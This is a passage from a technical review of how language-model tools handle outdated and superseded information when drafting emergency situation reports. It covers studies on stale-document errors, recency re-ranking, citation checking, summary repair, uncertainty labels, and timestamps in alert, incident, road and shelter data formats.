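Better knowledge gave little protection against outdated documents in medicine. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered between 92 and 100 per cent of the questions correctly without documents, depending on the field, yet one outdated document turned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers wrong. The damage was much smaller in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and policy (2 of 15). Ahmed and colleagues treat those small samples as stress tests, not estimates of how common the problem is. When they gave six models the current medical document instead, every model answered at least 86 of 87 questions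 correctly, so the models mostly followed whichever single document they had.

Asking the model whether a document is out of date is a poor safeguard. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the outdated document, it gave wrong answers to 35 of 53 questions it had answered correctly without a document. Some of these errors occurred because the model obeyed the prompt, but a drafting tool's prompt may well contain the same instruction.

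The poisoning rate has no direct equivalent in an EOC. GPT-5.5 may have learned in training that a medical guideline changed, but no model has learned that way whether Route 9 reopened at 15:40. $E_m$ would be almost empty, since without documents the model could only guess. An incident is therefore the harder case, because if the search returns only the deputy's message, the model has nothing to check it against.

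### Dates alone and a stated end of validity

If the newer document is missing, a date on the old one might warn the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals whose official sources make clear when the earlier recommendation stopped applying. Each model saw the same old document twice, once with an evaluation date before the change and once with a date after it, and chose between the old and new answers. The gap is the rate of old answers with the earlier date minus the rate with the later date. A gap of 1 means the model switched every time, and 0 means the date made no overall difference.

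| What the prompt gave | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates only | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| End of validity, in a sentence | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| End of validity, in a small table | 0.42 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B made the right switch on 6 of the 50 reversals. With a stated end of validity it made all 50.

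The contrast makes sense because a document's date shows how old it is but not when its advice stopped applying. In the dates-only runs, a model could recognize outdated advice only if it had learned of the change in training. When a document states when its validity ends, the model only has to compare two dates. Experiments on the internal states of the two large models support this explanation. When the researchers copied the internal state at the evaluation date in one version of a prompt into the other version, most of the model's preference for an answer moved with it. Some of the components that carried this effect also contributed to ordinary date comparisons and to decisions about whether a number passed a threshold.

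Checking an expiry time also requires only comparing two times. If a line reads "Route 9 closed, as of 14:10, do not use after 14:40", a large model drafting at 16:30 has a good chance of leaving it out. A small model that an EOC runs on its own computers is much less likely to do so, because the two small models still had gaps well below half.

### Ranking newer pages first

Another approach is to keep outdated pages from reaching the model. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) showed how hard this is. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to build 96,124 questions whose answers had changed, and set up a search engine over 219,463 current and historical documents. An ordinary search returned a current page in its top five results for 87 per cent of questions and an outdated page for 88 per cent. Ranking older pages lower reduced the figure for outdated pages to 50 per cent,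 but it also reduced the figure for current pages to 70 per cent.

A penalty for age can lower the ranking of pages that are still correct. In the invented fire, the 15:55 evacuation order would fall in the rankings all evening even though it was still in force.

Ahmed and colleagues tried a similar remedy. Their re-ranker reorders the search results by giving each document $d$ a score for the query $q$:

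$$s(d,q) = 0.5\cos(d,q) + 0.5\,r(d) + 0.1\,I(d).$$

Here $\cos(d,q)$ measures closeness in meaning. The recency term $r(d)$ runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest, and $I(d)$ is 1 if the document explicitly mentions supersession. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones.

With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. Three of the four improvements were statistically significant, but the poisoning rate stayed above 50 per cent in every case. Without dates, results ranged from a four-point improvement to a slight worsening, and none of the changes was significant. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document, so it did worse than a plain search.

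Accurate publication times can cause the same failure. Suppose an EOC adapts the formula to minutes and applies it to three documents about Route 9: the deputy's message of 14:10, the highway department's record of 15:40, and the county web update published at 16:25. If all three have a closeness of 0.8, the deputy's message scores 0.40, the highway record 0.73 and the web update 0.90. The stale web update ranks first, and would do so even if the word "reopened" earned the highway record the extra 0.1. If the formula used as-of times instead, the update's road closure would date from 14:10, the same as the deputy's. The highway record would then score 0.90 and both closures 0.40. The original formula, which counts in years, could not separate the three.

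### When the old and new pages both get through

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how models answer when an outdated passage appears alongside the correct one. They gave the models the current date and each document's last-modified time, and told them to prioritize the latest information. With one correct passage and two unhelpful ones, Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly 93.0 per cent of the time and gave a wrong or misleading answer 4.3 per cent. When an outdated passage replaced one of the unhelpful ones, correct answers fell to 81.1 per cent and wrong or misleading ones rose to 14.1 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers fell further, from 89.4 to 66.9 per cent.

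When the search had found only outdated text, the models tended to give confident, wrong answers. They admitted uncertainty more often when it had found neither current nor outdated text, so an old message can be worse for an EOC than no message.

The order of the passages also mattered, and the best order differed by model. Llama-3.1-70B did best with the newest passage first. Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.5 with the newest passage last and 7.8 with it first, on a scale that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A rule such as "put the latest report at the top" therefore needs testing on the model that will use it.

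*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (Özer and Yıldız, 2025) reports a related loss with facts that change from year to year, such as an athlete's team. The test used questions that Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly without documents. The model got 83 per cent of them right when it read a whole Wikipedia page from the nearest available year, which could also mention earlier answers, and 76 per cent when it read the latest version. Turning the page into short dated records of who, what and when raised the figure to 90 per cent, about the same as giving the model only the most relevant excerpts. For two smaller models, the records worked better than the excerpts.

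A similar step did not help in TREK. With adversarial documents and visible addresses, GPT-5.4-mini scored 35.4 per cent when it extracted each document's claim, date and source before comparing them, and 43.1 per cent when it answered directly. One likely reason is that many of the adversarial documents had false dates, while Wikipedia's dates were true. An EOC that keeps dated records also needs to make sure the dates are correct.

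### Why the estimates of harm differ

The studies seem to disagree about how much harm outdated text does.

| Study | What the model received | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The right pages and up to 20 outdated ones | About 6 points lost by GPT-5.4-mini |
| Ouyang and colleagues | The right passage, an outdated one and an unhelpful one | 12 to 23 points lost by three models |
| Özer and Yıldız | A Wikipedia page that may cover several years | 17 to 24 per cent of right answers lost by Llama-3.1-70B |
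| Ahmed and colleagues | One outdated document alone, neutral prompt | 30 and 37 per cent of right answers lost by two small models |

Much of the difference arises because the model could find the right answer in the documents in the first two studies, but had only its training to counter the outdated answer in the last. The studies also use different denominators. Qwen2.5-7B's 19 poisoned answers are 37 per cent of the 51 questions it had got right, but 22 per cent of all 87 medical questions. Instructions matter too, as the near-doubling under the "follow" prompt shows. Hu and colleagues' prompt worked in the opposite direction by telling the model how to handle superseded values.

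The models and texts also differ. GPT-5.4-mini is a 2026 model run at a high reasoning setting, and the models in the other three rows are older. The outdated passages in *HoH* were earlier versions of the same article and nearly identical to the current text, while Hu and colleagues used separate web pages. No study changed these features one at a time, so how much each one matters is a matter of judgment. Incident messages are probably closer to the *HoH* passages, because "Route 9 closed" and "Route 9 open" differ by one word. When nobody has typed up the later report, tests with a single outdated document are the closer comparison.

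TREK's two main findings are that distraction causes most failures after a web search and that outdated pages lowered scores by only about six points in the controlled runs. Distraction probably does more harm after a web search because the results also contain off-target and unreliable pages, which lower scores more than outdated ones do.

### Slower facts and simpler tasks

The facts in all these tests change slowly compared with those in an emergency. Hu and colleagues use facts that they say change over days or weeks, and exclude any that change by the minute. *HoH* uses monthly snapshots, Özer and Yıldız use yearly ones, and many of the medical and legal reversals overturned advice that had stood for years. None of the four teams used incident logs, where the old and new versions of a fact can have the same date, so a timestamp that gives only the day cannot distinguish them.

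The task is also simpler than drafting. Each test question concerns one matter, and in TREK the model is prompted to give only the final answer, with no explanation. The writer of a situation report can state that a deputy closed the road at 14:10 and that the highway department listed it as open at 15:40, which is often the most useful approach when the reports do not settle the matter. The tests give no credit for that. But a summary has to get many facts right at once. If a tool were right on each fact 95 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, a summary with 20 facts would be free of errors only 36 per cent of the time.

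An EOC could adapt TREK's method to its own records. Staff would take the log of a past incident up to a chosen time and ask the tool to summarize it. For each wrong line in the summary, they would ask again, giving the tool only the message that should have settled the point. If the tool then gets it right, they can add the other messages back to see whether those caused the error. If the log never contained that message, the problem arose before the model received the log.

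## Tests of machine-written situation reports and their citations

Situation reports are harder to grade than test questions with one answer, such as "Is Route 9 open?", because each report makes dozens of statements. Researchers have to decide what makes a report good before they can compare machine-written reports with human-written ones. They have counted the topics a report covers, compared its figures with official ones, and checked its statements against the sources it cites. Neither counting topics nor checking citations shows whether a fact is stale.

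### Full headings and missing figures

Kumar compared 121 reports by aid organisations with 261 by language models. The reports covered Cyclone Idai, Hurricanes Irma and Maria, the 2017 Puebla earthquake and the 2018 floods in Kerala. For each day of a disaster, two DeepSeek models read up to 400 English-language tweets and wrote a report from these alone. Tweets are a much poorer source than an EOC's logs. In some runs the models had only general instructions, and in others they also had the names and definitions of the fifteen types of information that Kumar had drawn from the Idai reports.

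Another language model then judged whether each type was absent (0), partial (0.5) or present (1). A report's completeness is the average of these marks, so a report with nine types present, four partial and two absent scores 11 out of 15, or 0.73.

With Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash as judge, the best combination of model and prompt averaged 0.827 on Idai and the human reports 0.821. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the three other judges that Kumar tried all ranked the human reports first. The human reports were also at a disadvantage because the judges saw only 20,000 characters of each report, and 30 of the 56 Idai reports were longer than that. When Gemini judged 12 long reports from three of the disasters in full, their average rose by 0.056, about nine times the machine's lead on Idai. The machine reports therefore covered, at most, roughly as many topics as the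 human ones.

The machine reports did much worse on figures. Kumar checked these with a program that looks for exact matches between numbers, with no model as judge. On Idai, Irma and Maria, the machine reports reproduced 11.0, 5.4 and 8.9 per cent of the figures in the aid organisations' reports of the same day. For deaths, injuries and missing people, the shares were 33.0, 52.1 and 12.5 per cent.

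Most of the official figures were not in the posts, so a better model could not have recovered them. The program found between 14 and 20 per cent of them somewhere in the day's tweets, but that is an overestimate. When Kumar checked 25 of these matches by hand, only four referred to the same thing. The rest were coincidences, as when "12" is the number of trucks in one text and the number of deaths in the other.

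The machine reports contained few invented figures. Between 85 and 90 per cent of their numbers appeared in the posts, and 24 of the 25 matches that Kumar checked by hand were genuine. Only about 15 per cent of the machine figures also appeared in the aid organisations' official reports from the same day, so most could be traced to a post but not confirmed by an official report. Kumar points out that a figure missing from an official report is unverified and may still be true.

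The best machine reports scored lower than the human reports on what Kumar calls data currency and report metadata in all 12 combinations of disaster and judge, by 0.200 to 0.458. This type covers a report's date, issuing organisation, series number and authority. Other gaps were less consistent. Under one judge, the machine reports were 0.288 behind on displaced people for Idai but slightly ahead for Irma. Kumar's explanation for the consistent gap is that tweets don't set a report's number, date or authority, so the models had nowhere to get them.

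An EOC's tool should do better on both measures. It would read logs, alerts and feeds that contain official counts, and its software can print the date and the office's name on every draft. Getting the date right is harder, because software that prints it automatically can open a draft with "As of 16:30" above facts from 15:30.

The completeness score would not reveal the mistake. "Route 9 is closed" and "Route 9 is open" both count as information about access, whatever the time. A draft made of four outdated sentences would score the same as one made of four current ones.

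Text-similarity scores are no better a guide. BERTScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning, tended to fall as completeness rose on Idai, Irma and Maria (correlations of about −0.43 to −0.47). A 2026 competition for automatic situation reports still bases half of its ranking on BERTScore. An EOC choosing a tool should therefore ask a vendor for more than a similarity score.

Kumar's work is a single-author preprint. Kumar also approved the list of fifteen types and did the only human check of the judges, agreeing with Gemini on 91 of 100 items. The results on figures are more reliable than the rest of the study because they depend on neither the list nor the judges. They support Kumar's advice that reviewers check a draft's figures, dates and sources, and not be reassured by its headings.

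### Citation precision and recall

A tool can make that check easier by linking each statement to its source. In *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025) describe a system that does this without human help. They ran it on 1,117 documents about 13 emergencies, each limited to one week. The system splits the documents into four-sentence paragraphs and groups them by topic. A language model writes questions about each group, and a second model discards questions that are vague, political, historical or about another country. The system then answers the remaining questions by RAG, with a citation for each claim, and condenses the answers into summaries. Each report costs less than two dollars to produce.

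The researchers judged the citations by recall and precision. *Citation recall* measures whether the passages cited for a statement, taken together, support the whole statement. *Citation precision* measures whether each cited passage, judged separately, supports the statement. Annotators could rate the support as full, partial or none.

A short draft about the invented fire shows the difference.

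| Statement at 16:30 | Cited source | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| The shelter is at the fairgrounds | Shelter manager's call, 16:05 | Yes |
| Zone 4 is under an evacuation order | County alert, 15:55 | Yes |
| | Deputy's message, 14:10 | No |
| The fire is 20 per cent contained | Fire crew's message, 15:00 | No |
| Route 9 is closed | Deputy's message, 14:10 | Yes |

Three of the four statements have support, so recall is 75 per cent. Three of the five citations are good, so precision is 60 per cent. The stray citation on the evacuation order lowers precision but not recall, because the county alert supports that statement by itself.

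Annotators checked 130 answers from the real system, ten from each emergency. Of the 983 claims in those answers, 76.4 per cent were fully supported by their citations and 5.9 per cent were partly supported, which leaves about 18 per cent with no support. The paper's text puts the unsupported share at about 13 per cent, which doesn't match its table. Of the 1,146 citations, 76.3 per cent fully supported their claims and 5.9 per cent partly did.

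These failures vary in seriousness. Decostanzi and colleagues classed 5.1 per cent of citations as incorrect, 4.5 per cent as inferred (the model had combined or interpreted passages to reach a claim that none of them states), 4.3 per cent as unnecessary and 3.0 per cent as hallucinations. An unnecessary citation wastes a reviewer's time but does little other harm. If the 3 per cent hallucination rate applied to each statement, a 40-statement situation report would contain about one invention on average.

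Some bad answers arose when the sources lacked the relevant information. The model would write that the sources gave no clear answer and then speculate anyway. An EOC's tool will often lack information too, for example when a report has a containment section but no containment report is available. Its designers should let it leave such sections blank.

Five people with experience of situation reports, four from UNICEF and one from Data Friendly Space, compared the new system with two others. Most of those who ranked the three preferred the new one, but none did particularly well on reliability. The researchers attribute this to the strict standards of aid work, where a single bad citation can undermine trust in a whole report.

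### Why a stale fact passes

Suppose a reviewer deletes the containment sentence from the draft in the table, because its source doesn't mention containment, and removes the stray citation from the evacuation order. Every remaining statement now has support and every remaining citation is good, so precision and recall are both 100 per cent. But the draft still lists Route 9 as closed, although the highway department recorded it as open fifty minutes earlier.

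Checking whether the cited source supports a statement can catch hallucinated facts, but it can't catch stale ones, because their sources do support them. A more careful reviewer or a more accurate model would still pass a stale fact. As citation checking improves, it removes more of the hallucinated facts, so the remaining errors are increasingly stale facts with genuine sources.

The check can even reject a true statement. If the draft mistakenly cited the deputy's message for "Route 9 is open", the reviewer would find that the source contradicts the statement and might change "open" to "closed".

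Software can make the same mistake. After the model has written an answer, Decostanzi and colleagues' system compares each claim $x_i$ with the retrieved documents and cites the one with the highest score, provided that the score passes a threshold:

$$s_{ij} = 0.8\,J(x_i,d_j) + 0.2\cos(q,d_j).$$

$J$ is the number of distinct words that the claim and document $d_j$ share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The second term measures how close the document is in meaning to the original question $q$, and neither term takes time into account.

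Suppose a report claims "Route 9 is closed" and the two available messages are "Route 9 closed" and "Route 9 reopened". The claim and the first message share three of their four distinct words ($J = 0.75$), while the claim and the second share two of five ($J = 0.4$). If both messages have a closeness of 0.8 to the question, they score 0.76 and 0.48. The software would therefore cite the old closure message, which is the correct source for the outdated claim. The formula's designers intended it to repair only citations, so the claim itself stays uncorrected.

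*Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that support and contradiction can occur together. The work was done in 2023 with GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. One of the three datasets was CrisisFACTS, a collection of tweets, Reddit posts and news excerpts about disasters, designed around the needs of FEMA's crisis managers. The other two contained news articles and reports on cyber threats.

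GPT-3.5 wrote some of the summaries directly from the documents. For the others, a program first extracted important sentences and GPT-3.5 then paraphrased them. The summaries had no citations, so another program found the three source sentences closest in meaning to each summary sentence. Three analysts then rated how fully the source sentences supported the summary sentence and, separately, judged whether any of them contradicted it.

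With the paraphrased extracts, 58.9 per cent of the analysts' judgments on the disaster data were "full support", compared with at least 74 per cent on the other datasets. Contradictions made up 8.9 per cent of the disaster judgments, whichever way GPT-3.5 had written the summary. Some arose because the source excerpts were cut off so badly that they made no sense. Six were factual conflicts, mostly time shifts, where the source sentence described a different moment in the event. The cyber summaries, each based on a single document, had no time shifts. The disaster summaries drew on many documents from different times, as a summary of an EOC's log would.

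Each percentage comes from only 30 summary sentences, each judged by three analysts, so 8.9 per cent is eight judgments out of 90. The analysts also disagreed on the disaster data, where one reported 11 contradictions, another four and the third none. The annotation form had "no" already selected for the contradiction question, which may have hidden some contradictions.

The clearest cases are in the news data, where B and colleagues list five machine-written sentences that conflicted with a source because of a time shift. For three of the five, at least one analyst had also marked the sentence as fully supported. The instructions allowed this because one supporting source sentence was enough for full support, regardless of the other two. In all three cases, the conflict was with the second or third source sentence, so a reviewer who opened only the first link would not have seen it.

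The study does not record which source was newer, so in some of these cases the summary may have been current and the conflicting source out of date. A reviewer who finds a contradiction should compare the sources' times before she changes anything.

### Searching for later reports on the same matter

A citation check needs a second question: "Does any later report on the same matter disagree?" Let $s$ be a statement about matter $m$, let $c$ be the source it cites, and let $t(c)$ be the as-of time of the fact in that source. The statement passes only if $c$ supports it and no report $r$ about $m$ contradicts it with

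$$t(r) > t(c).$$

For Route 9, $t(c)$ is 14:10. The reviewer searches for later information about the road and finds the highway department's 15:40 record, so the statement fails. She also finds the county's 16:25 web update, but its closure information also dates from 14:10, so it cannot confirm the deputy's message. When a later report does agree with a statement, the reviewer should cite that report instead.

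The wording of a search affects which reports it finds. A search for "Route 9 is closed" favours documents about closures, so it is better to search for the road and read everything after 14:10. A deputy might also use a local name for a road that the highway department lists by number. A search for "school" could miss the shelter manager's report, which might mention only the fairgrounds, so it is better to search for the shelter. Similarly, a search for "injured" could miss a hospital's message that someone has died.

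Each question catches errors that the other misses, as the five kinds of error from the invented fire show.

| Error in the draft | Reading the cited source | Searching for later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated fact: "20 per cent contained" | Catches it | May find nothing to contradict it |
| Stale fact: "Route 9 is closed" | Misses it | Catches it if the later report is in the records |
| Wrong time: "an evacuation order since 14:20" | Catches it if the reader notices that the 14:20 alert was a warning | Catches it, because the order came at 15:55 |
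| Wrong source: "the highway department reports that the shelter has moved" | Catches it | Misses it, because the move is real |
| Dropped hedge: "the fire has injured three people", at 15:05 | Catches it if the reader compares the wording | Misses it, because nothing newer exists yet |

The search cannot find a report that nobody has entered, such as the hospital's call that was written on a sticky note. An empty result means only that the records contain nothing newer, so a reviewer checking a statement that could get someone killed should not take it to mean that nothing has changed.

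Software can run the search quickly and sort the results by as-of time if the records contain one. It is less clear whether a model should also decide which report prevails, because models often answer from an old document even when they also have the new one. The safer design shows a person the competing reports side by side, with their times.

### Local repair or a full rewrite

Zou and colleagues built a system that automatically revises a draft when a later report turns up, and tested it on StreamSum, their collection of synthetic news timelines. Each timeline has four or five updates. A small language model, LLaMA-3-8B, drafted a summary from the first half, and the system then had to correct that draft using the whole timeline.

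The system works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A detector uses the updated reports to score each token in the draft by how likely it is to need changing. The system blanks out the highest-scoring tokens, up to 64 on StreamSum. A diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, then fills the blanks using the updated reports and the words around each gap. The rest of the draft stays the same.

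To train the detector on artificial mistakes, the researchers blanked out parts of good summaries and their sources, had a model fill some of the gaps in the summaries, and taught the detector to recognise words that differed from the original. The training did not specifically address time. The detector identifies words that fit the reports badly, so a harmless paraphrase can count against a sentence as much as an old death toll does.

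The table gives the main results on 500 test timelines. The support score is an automatic estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the whole timeline supports the summary.

| Method | Support score | Share of text changed | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale draft, unchanged | 0.543 | – | – |
| Local repair in one step | 0.635 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| Local repair in 32 steps | 0.690 | 0.31 | 7.7 |
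| Criticise, then revise | 0.717 | 0.27 | 9.5 |
| Full rewrite | 0.860 | 0.87 | 7.7 |

Full rewriting was by far the most accurate method and took no longer than the 32-step repair, but it changed nearly all of the text. Local repair changed only about a third of the text, but it raised the support score by less than half as much as full rewriting. An older method, in which one model criticises the faulty sentences and then revises them, scored higher than the 32-step repair and preserved more of the draft, though it was slower. One-step repair is quick enough to run after every new message, but it fixed the least.

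One of the researchers also read ten StreamSum examples without knowing which system had produced each summary. The stale drafts contained an average of 3.7 outdated claims. Repair reduced that to 1.7, and full rewriting reduced it to zero. Seven of the ten repaired summaries still contained at least one unsupported claim. Ten examples read by one person are limited evidence, but an EOC could hardly release a summary with one or two outdated claims.

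Correcting only part of a sentence can also introduce a new error. If the draft reads "Zone 4 has been under an evacuation warning since 14:20" and the software replaces only "warning" with "order", the new sentence has the right status but the wrong time, and it looks more current than the old one. A person editing in a hurry can make the same mistake.

The case for local repair is stronger when little has changed. Zou and colleagues also tested summaries of ordinary conversations, where the early draft was usually still accurate and the average support score was 0.851. Repairing only the quarter of drafts that the detector rated riskiest raised the average to 0.879. Repairing every draft gave 0.858, and rewriting every draft lowered it to 0.826, because unnecessary changes introduced errors.

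An EOC could reasonably do both, editing the last summary after a quiet half hour and writing a new one after a wind shift has changed half the facts. A full rewrite also adds review work that the support score doesn't measure. If 87 per cent of the text is different, a reviewer's approval of the previous version is almost useless, and she has to check the whole summary again.

StreamSum probably makes full rewriting look better than it would in an ordinary hour at an EOC. Language models wrote the timelines, starting from real news articles, and the researchers kept those in which later updates were essential to the final summary. They selected them partly with the same automatic score they later used to compare the methods. Only ten of the 500 test timelines were mainly about a change of status, which is the usual change for a road or an evacuation zone. The system was also given the later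 report in every timeline, so the results apply only once that report has been found.

### Labels for uncertain statements

When the only source for a statement is weak and no later report exists, as with the fire crew's "three injured, unconfirmed" at 15:00, a draft can keep the statement and mark it as uncertain. This gives officials information they need without making it look verified.

Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026), in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, had Google's small Gemma-2-9B language model assess tweets about six earthquakes. The model compared each tweet with estimates from PAGER, a US Geological Survey system that estimates an earthquake's shaking, deaths and economic losses soon after it happens. It then rated the tweet's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The researchers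 ran the model three times on each tweet and averaged the answers. Their abstract mentions over 200,000 tweets, but the counts in their results add up to 28,681.

They then split the tweets into four groups, using cutoffs of 3 for plausibility and 50 for confidence, and had the model write a separate report on each group. Plausible tweets with high confidence could go into a first briefing. Plausible tweets with low confidence, such as an early report of a damaged bridge, would be candidates for checking. Implausible tweets with high confidence might be rumours or real local exceptions.

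To measure how much the labels varied, Douglas and colleagues used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of tweets with plausibility $k$. $H$ is 0 if every tweet has the same rating and 2.32 bits if the five ratings are equally common. It ranged from 0.89 bits for the 2021 Haiti earthquake to 1.82 for the 2014 earthquake in Napa, California. Many confidence ratings were at or near 100, a known habit of models when someone asks how sure they are.

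The labels changed some reports more than others. The average similarity in meaning between one group's report and the other reports on the same earthquake ranged from 0.65 to 0.91, where 1 is identical. Reports based on all the tweets together scored between 0.85 and 0.88.

These results don't show that the labels were right. A model that assigned plausibility at random would reach an entropy close to the maximum, and random groups of tweets could also produce different reports. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test factual accuracy or ask emergency staff to use the reports. Their study shows that a pipeline can produce and carry such labels, but an EOC has no evidence yet that the labels would help anyone decide what to check.

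The method is also weak at catching stale facts, because the PAGER estimate stayed fixed for each earthquake and could not help the model tell a current claim from an old one. "The bridge is closed" would be just as plausible after the bridge reopened. Broad estimates also miss local exceptions. The researchers give the example of a high-rise in Bangkok that collapsed in March 2025 during an earthquake centred in Myanmar, although the rest of the city had little structural damage. A true report of that collapse might have received a low plausibility rating.

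The confidence number is the model's certainty about its own plausibility rating, so a rumour rated implausible can still have a confidence of 95. A reader could also easily mistake "Confidence 95" beside a claim for a 95 per cent chance that the claim is true.

For a log of official messages, it may be better to keep the source's own hedge, but models do not reliably do so. In B and colleagues' cyber data, GPT-3.5 strengthened a source's "likely" when it paraphrased a sentence about whether a network had been compromised. Few readers would notice that change without the original beside them. In the invented fire, "three injured (fire crew, 15:00, unconfirmed)" shows who made the report, when they made it and how sure they were. A reviewer can check each of those details against the radio log, but she could not check a confidence score of 80 that way.

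## Timestamps, expiry times and live data feeds

Much of the information that reaches an EOC already has times attached because other software uses them. Public alerts, status forms, road feeds and shelter feeds all have time fields, but few of these fields record when somebody last confirmed a fact. Many of the times also disappear when someone copies the text into a language model.

### Alerts that name the message they replace

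The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is a standard format for public warnings that lets a single message set off sirens, phone calls and broadcast captions. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), from the international standards body OASIS, defines four time fields.

| Field | Meaning | Required? | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| sent | When the sender originated the message | Yes | – |
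| effective | When the information takes effect | No | Assume the "sent" time |
| onset | When the event should begin | No | No rule |
| expires | When the information expires | No | Each recipient sets its own policy |

None of these is quite an as-of time. This hardly matters for an evacuation order, because it takes effect when an official issues it. But if an alert reports water over a bridge, someone may have seen the water half an hour before the "sent" time.

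Each message also has a type. An "Update" supersedes earlier messages and a "Cancel" withdraws them. The "references" field identifies those earlier messages by sender, identifier and time sent, so software can find them without comparing text.

The link works only if the sender fills in the reference field. OASIS makes the field optional, while Google's *Event changes or expiration*, guidance for publishers of alert feeds, requires at least one reference in every Update or Cancel. If a county issues its evacuation order as a new "Alert", nothing in the data connects it to the earlier warning. An Update also replaces the entire earlier message. If the first alert put Zones 4 and 5 under a warning and the Update mentions only Zone 4, software that strictly follows the standard will drop the warning for Zone 5.

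Alerts can also end without a later message for a reviewer to find. Google's preferred method is to set an expiry time and explain in the text that the alert will end by itself. When an evacuation alert expires this way, the reviewer can't be sure whether the county lifted the order or let the message lapse while the order stayed in force. An EOC should therefore phone the county before removing an expired evacuation alert from a summary, since readers could take its absence as permission to go home.

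### One set of times for a whole form

US incident staff report on significant incidents using the ICS-209 form, which goes to emergency operations centres, dispatch centres and elected officials. The Kansas State Fire Marshal's instructions for the form, *ICS 209 Incident Status Summary*, describe it as a "snapshot in time". Staff must enter the start and end of the period it covers, and when they prepared and submitted it. They must also mark it as Initial, Update or Final. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's data standard, *ICS 209 Report Status* (2023), defines every report between the first and the last as an Update.

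An ICS-209 Update does not identify the report it replaces, and the report number is optional, so software has to order the reports by time. Those times apply to the whole form, except that attached map data has a separate collection time. Staff usually complete a form each day or each operational period (the interval for which commanders plan), and a reader can't tell whether they counted the injured at the start or end of that period. Miami County's form is better in this respect because it has separate "as of" blanks.

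According to the instructions, the form goes out of date, so coordinating staff should agree on authoritative sources for newer information when an incident is changing quickly. Staff must include the road number and duration when reporting road closures, and must not estimate deaths. They should mark other estimates "est.", which keeps the hedge next to the number. The entry for road closures and evacuations mistakenly refers to "the period being reported in Block 6". Block 6 holds the time the incident started, and the reporting period is in Block 11.

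### Road and shelter feeds

US road agencies publish roadworks data in a format called the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), which ITE's *CWZ Implementation Guide and Standard* continues under the name Connected Work Zones. *Schema Structure*, the technology company Rekor's documentation of WZDx version 4.2, lists two fields named "update_date". One gives the time a computer generated the whole file. The other belongs to a single road event and gives the time someone last updated the event or confirmed it was up to date.

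The event's own time is the closest thing to an as-of time in any of these formats, but a change to any part of the record refreshes it. An employee who corrects the spelling of a road name can therefore make an unchecked closure look recently confirmed. The file's time is much less useful because of the republication problem again: a feed generated at 16:29 may contain a Route 9 record that nobody has touched since 15:40.

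WZDx also has optional flags that show whether a person or device has verified that work started or ended. Without them, an end time may only be a plan, and a road due to reopen at 15:40 may still be shut. Rekor lists only two types of event, work zones and detours, so a road that a deputy has closed because of a fire may appear only in another feed.

Shelter data are weaker. FEMA's *NSS/OpenShelters*, which describes a national map of open shelters, explains that FEMA's database synchronises with the Red Cross database every morning and that the map checks FEMA's database every 20 minutes for the rest of the day. If the shelter in the invented fire were on this map and somebody entered its 16:05 move in FEMA's database at once, the map would show the move by about 16:25. If somebody entered it only in the Red Cross database, the map would apparently not show it until the next morning.

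The field list in FEMA's *Shelter Locations* has codes for open, closed, full, alert and standby shelters, dates of opening and closing, and a "reporting period". It has no field for when the status was last confirmed, so a shelter that staff checked five minutes ago can look the same as one that opened on Monday and hasn't been checked since.

### What copying removes

If an analyst pastes the raw data into a model, all these fields are included. But people more often copy what they see on a screen or page, which leaves out many of the fields.

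| Source | What usually survives | What is easily lost |
|---|---|---|
| CAP alert | Headline, description, instructions | Sent and expiry times, message type, references |
| ICS-209 | The figures and remarks | Reporting period, version, time prepared |
| Road feed | Road name, description, lane status | Event's update time, verification flags |
| Shelter feed | Name, address, status | Opening and closing dates |

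The ICS-209's layout makes this worse. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Incident Status Summary (ICS 209)* puts the times near the top of the first page and casualties on the second, so an analyst who copies only the second page omits the times. The casualty table has one column for the current reporting period and another for the total to date. Without the column headings, a model may present the current period's injuries as the total.

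A CAP alert can lose information that matters even more than its times. Its status field separates real alerts from tests and exercises, so a drill can read like a real evacuation order if the status is left out. Its certainty field separates what someone has observed from what is only likely or possible. Leaving that out is another way of dropping a hedge, because a forecast can then read like an observation.

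Time zones cause a different error, because WZDx times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), while a radio log is probably in local time. If local time at the invented fire is seven hours behind UTC, the highway department's 15:40 record is marked 22:40. If the copied text omits the zone, the record appears to come from six hours in the future.

An EOC can avoid most of these losses by having software read the fields and write the times into each line before passing it to the model. The line should include the expiry time, because Ahmed and colleagues found that large models mostly ignored a bare date but nearly always followed a stated expiry time.

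### A rule for age and replacement

The software can also test the facts itself, which doesn't require a language model:

1. Store each fact with its place, type, source and as-of time.
2. Compute its age by subtracting the as-of time from the current time.
3. Flag the fact for a person to confirm if its age exceeds the limit for its type.
4. Replace the fact if a later record covers the same matter.
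5. Block the fact from the draft if it has no as-of time.

In symbols, a fact of type $k$ with as-of time $t$ needs confirmation at time $T$ if

$$T - t > L_k,$$

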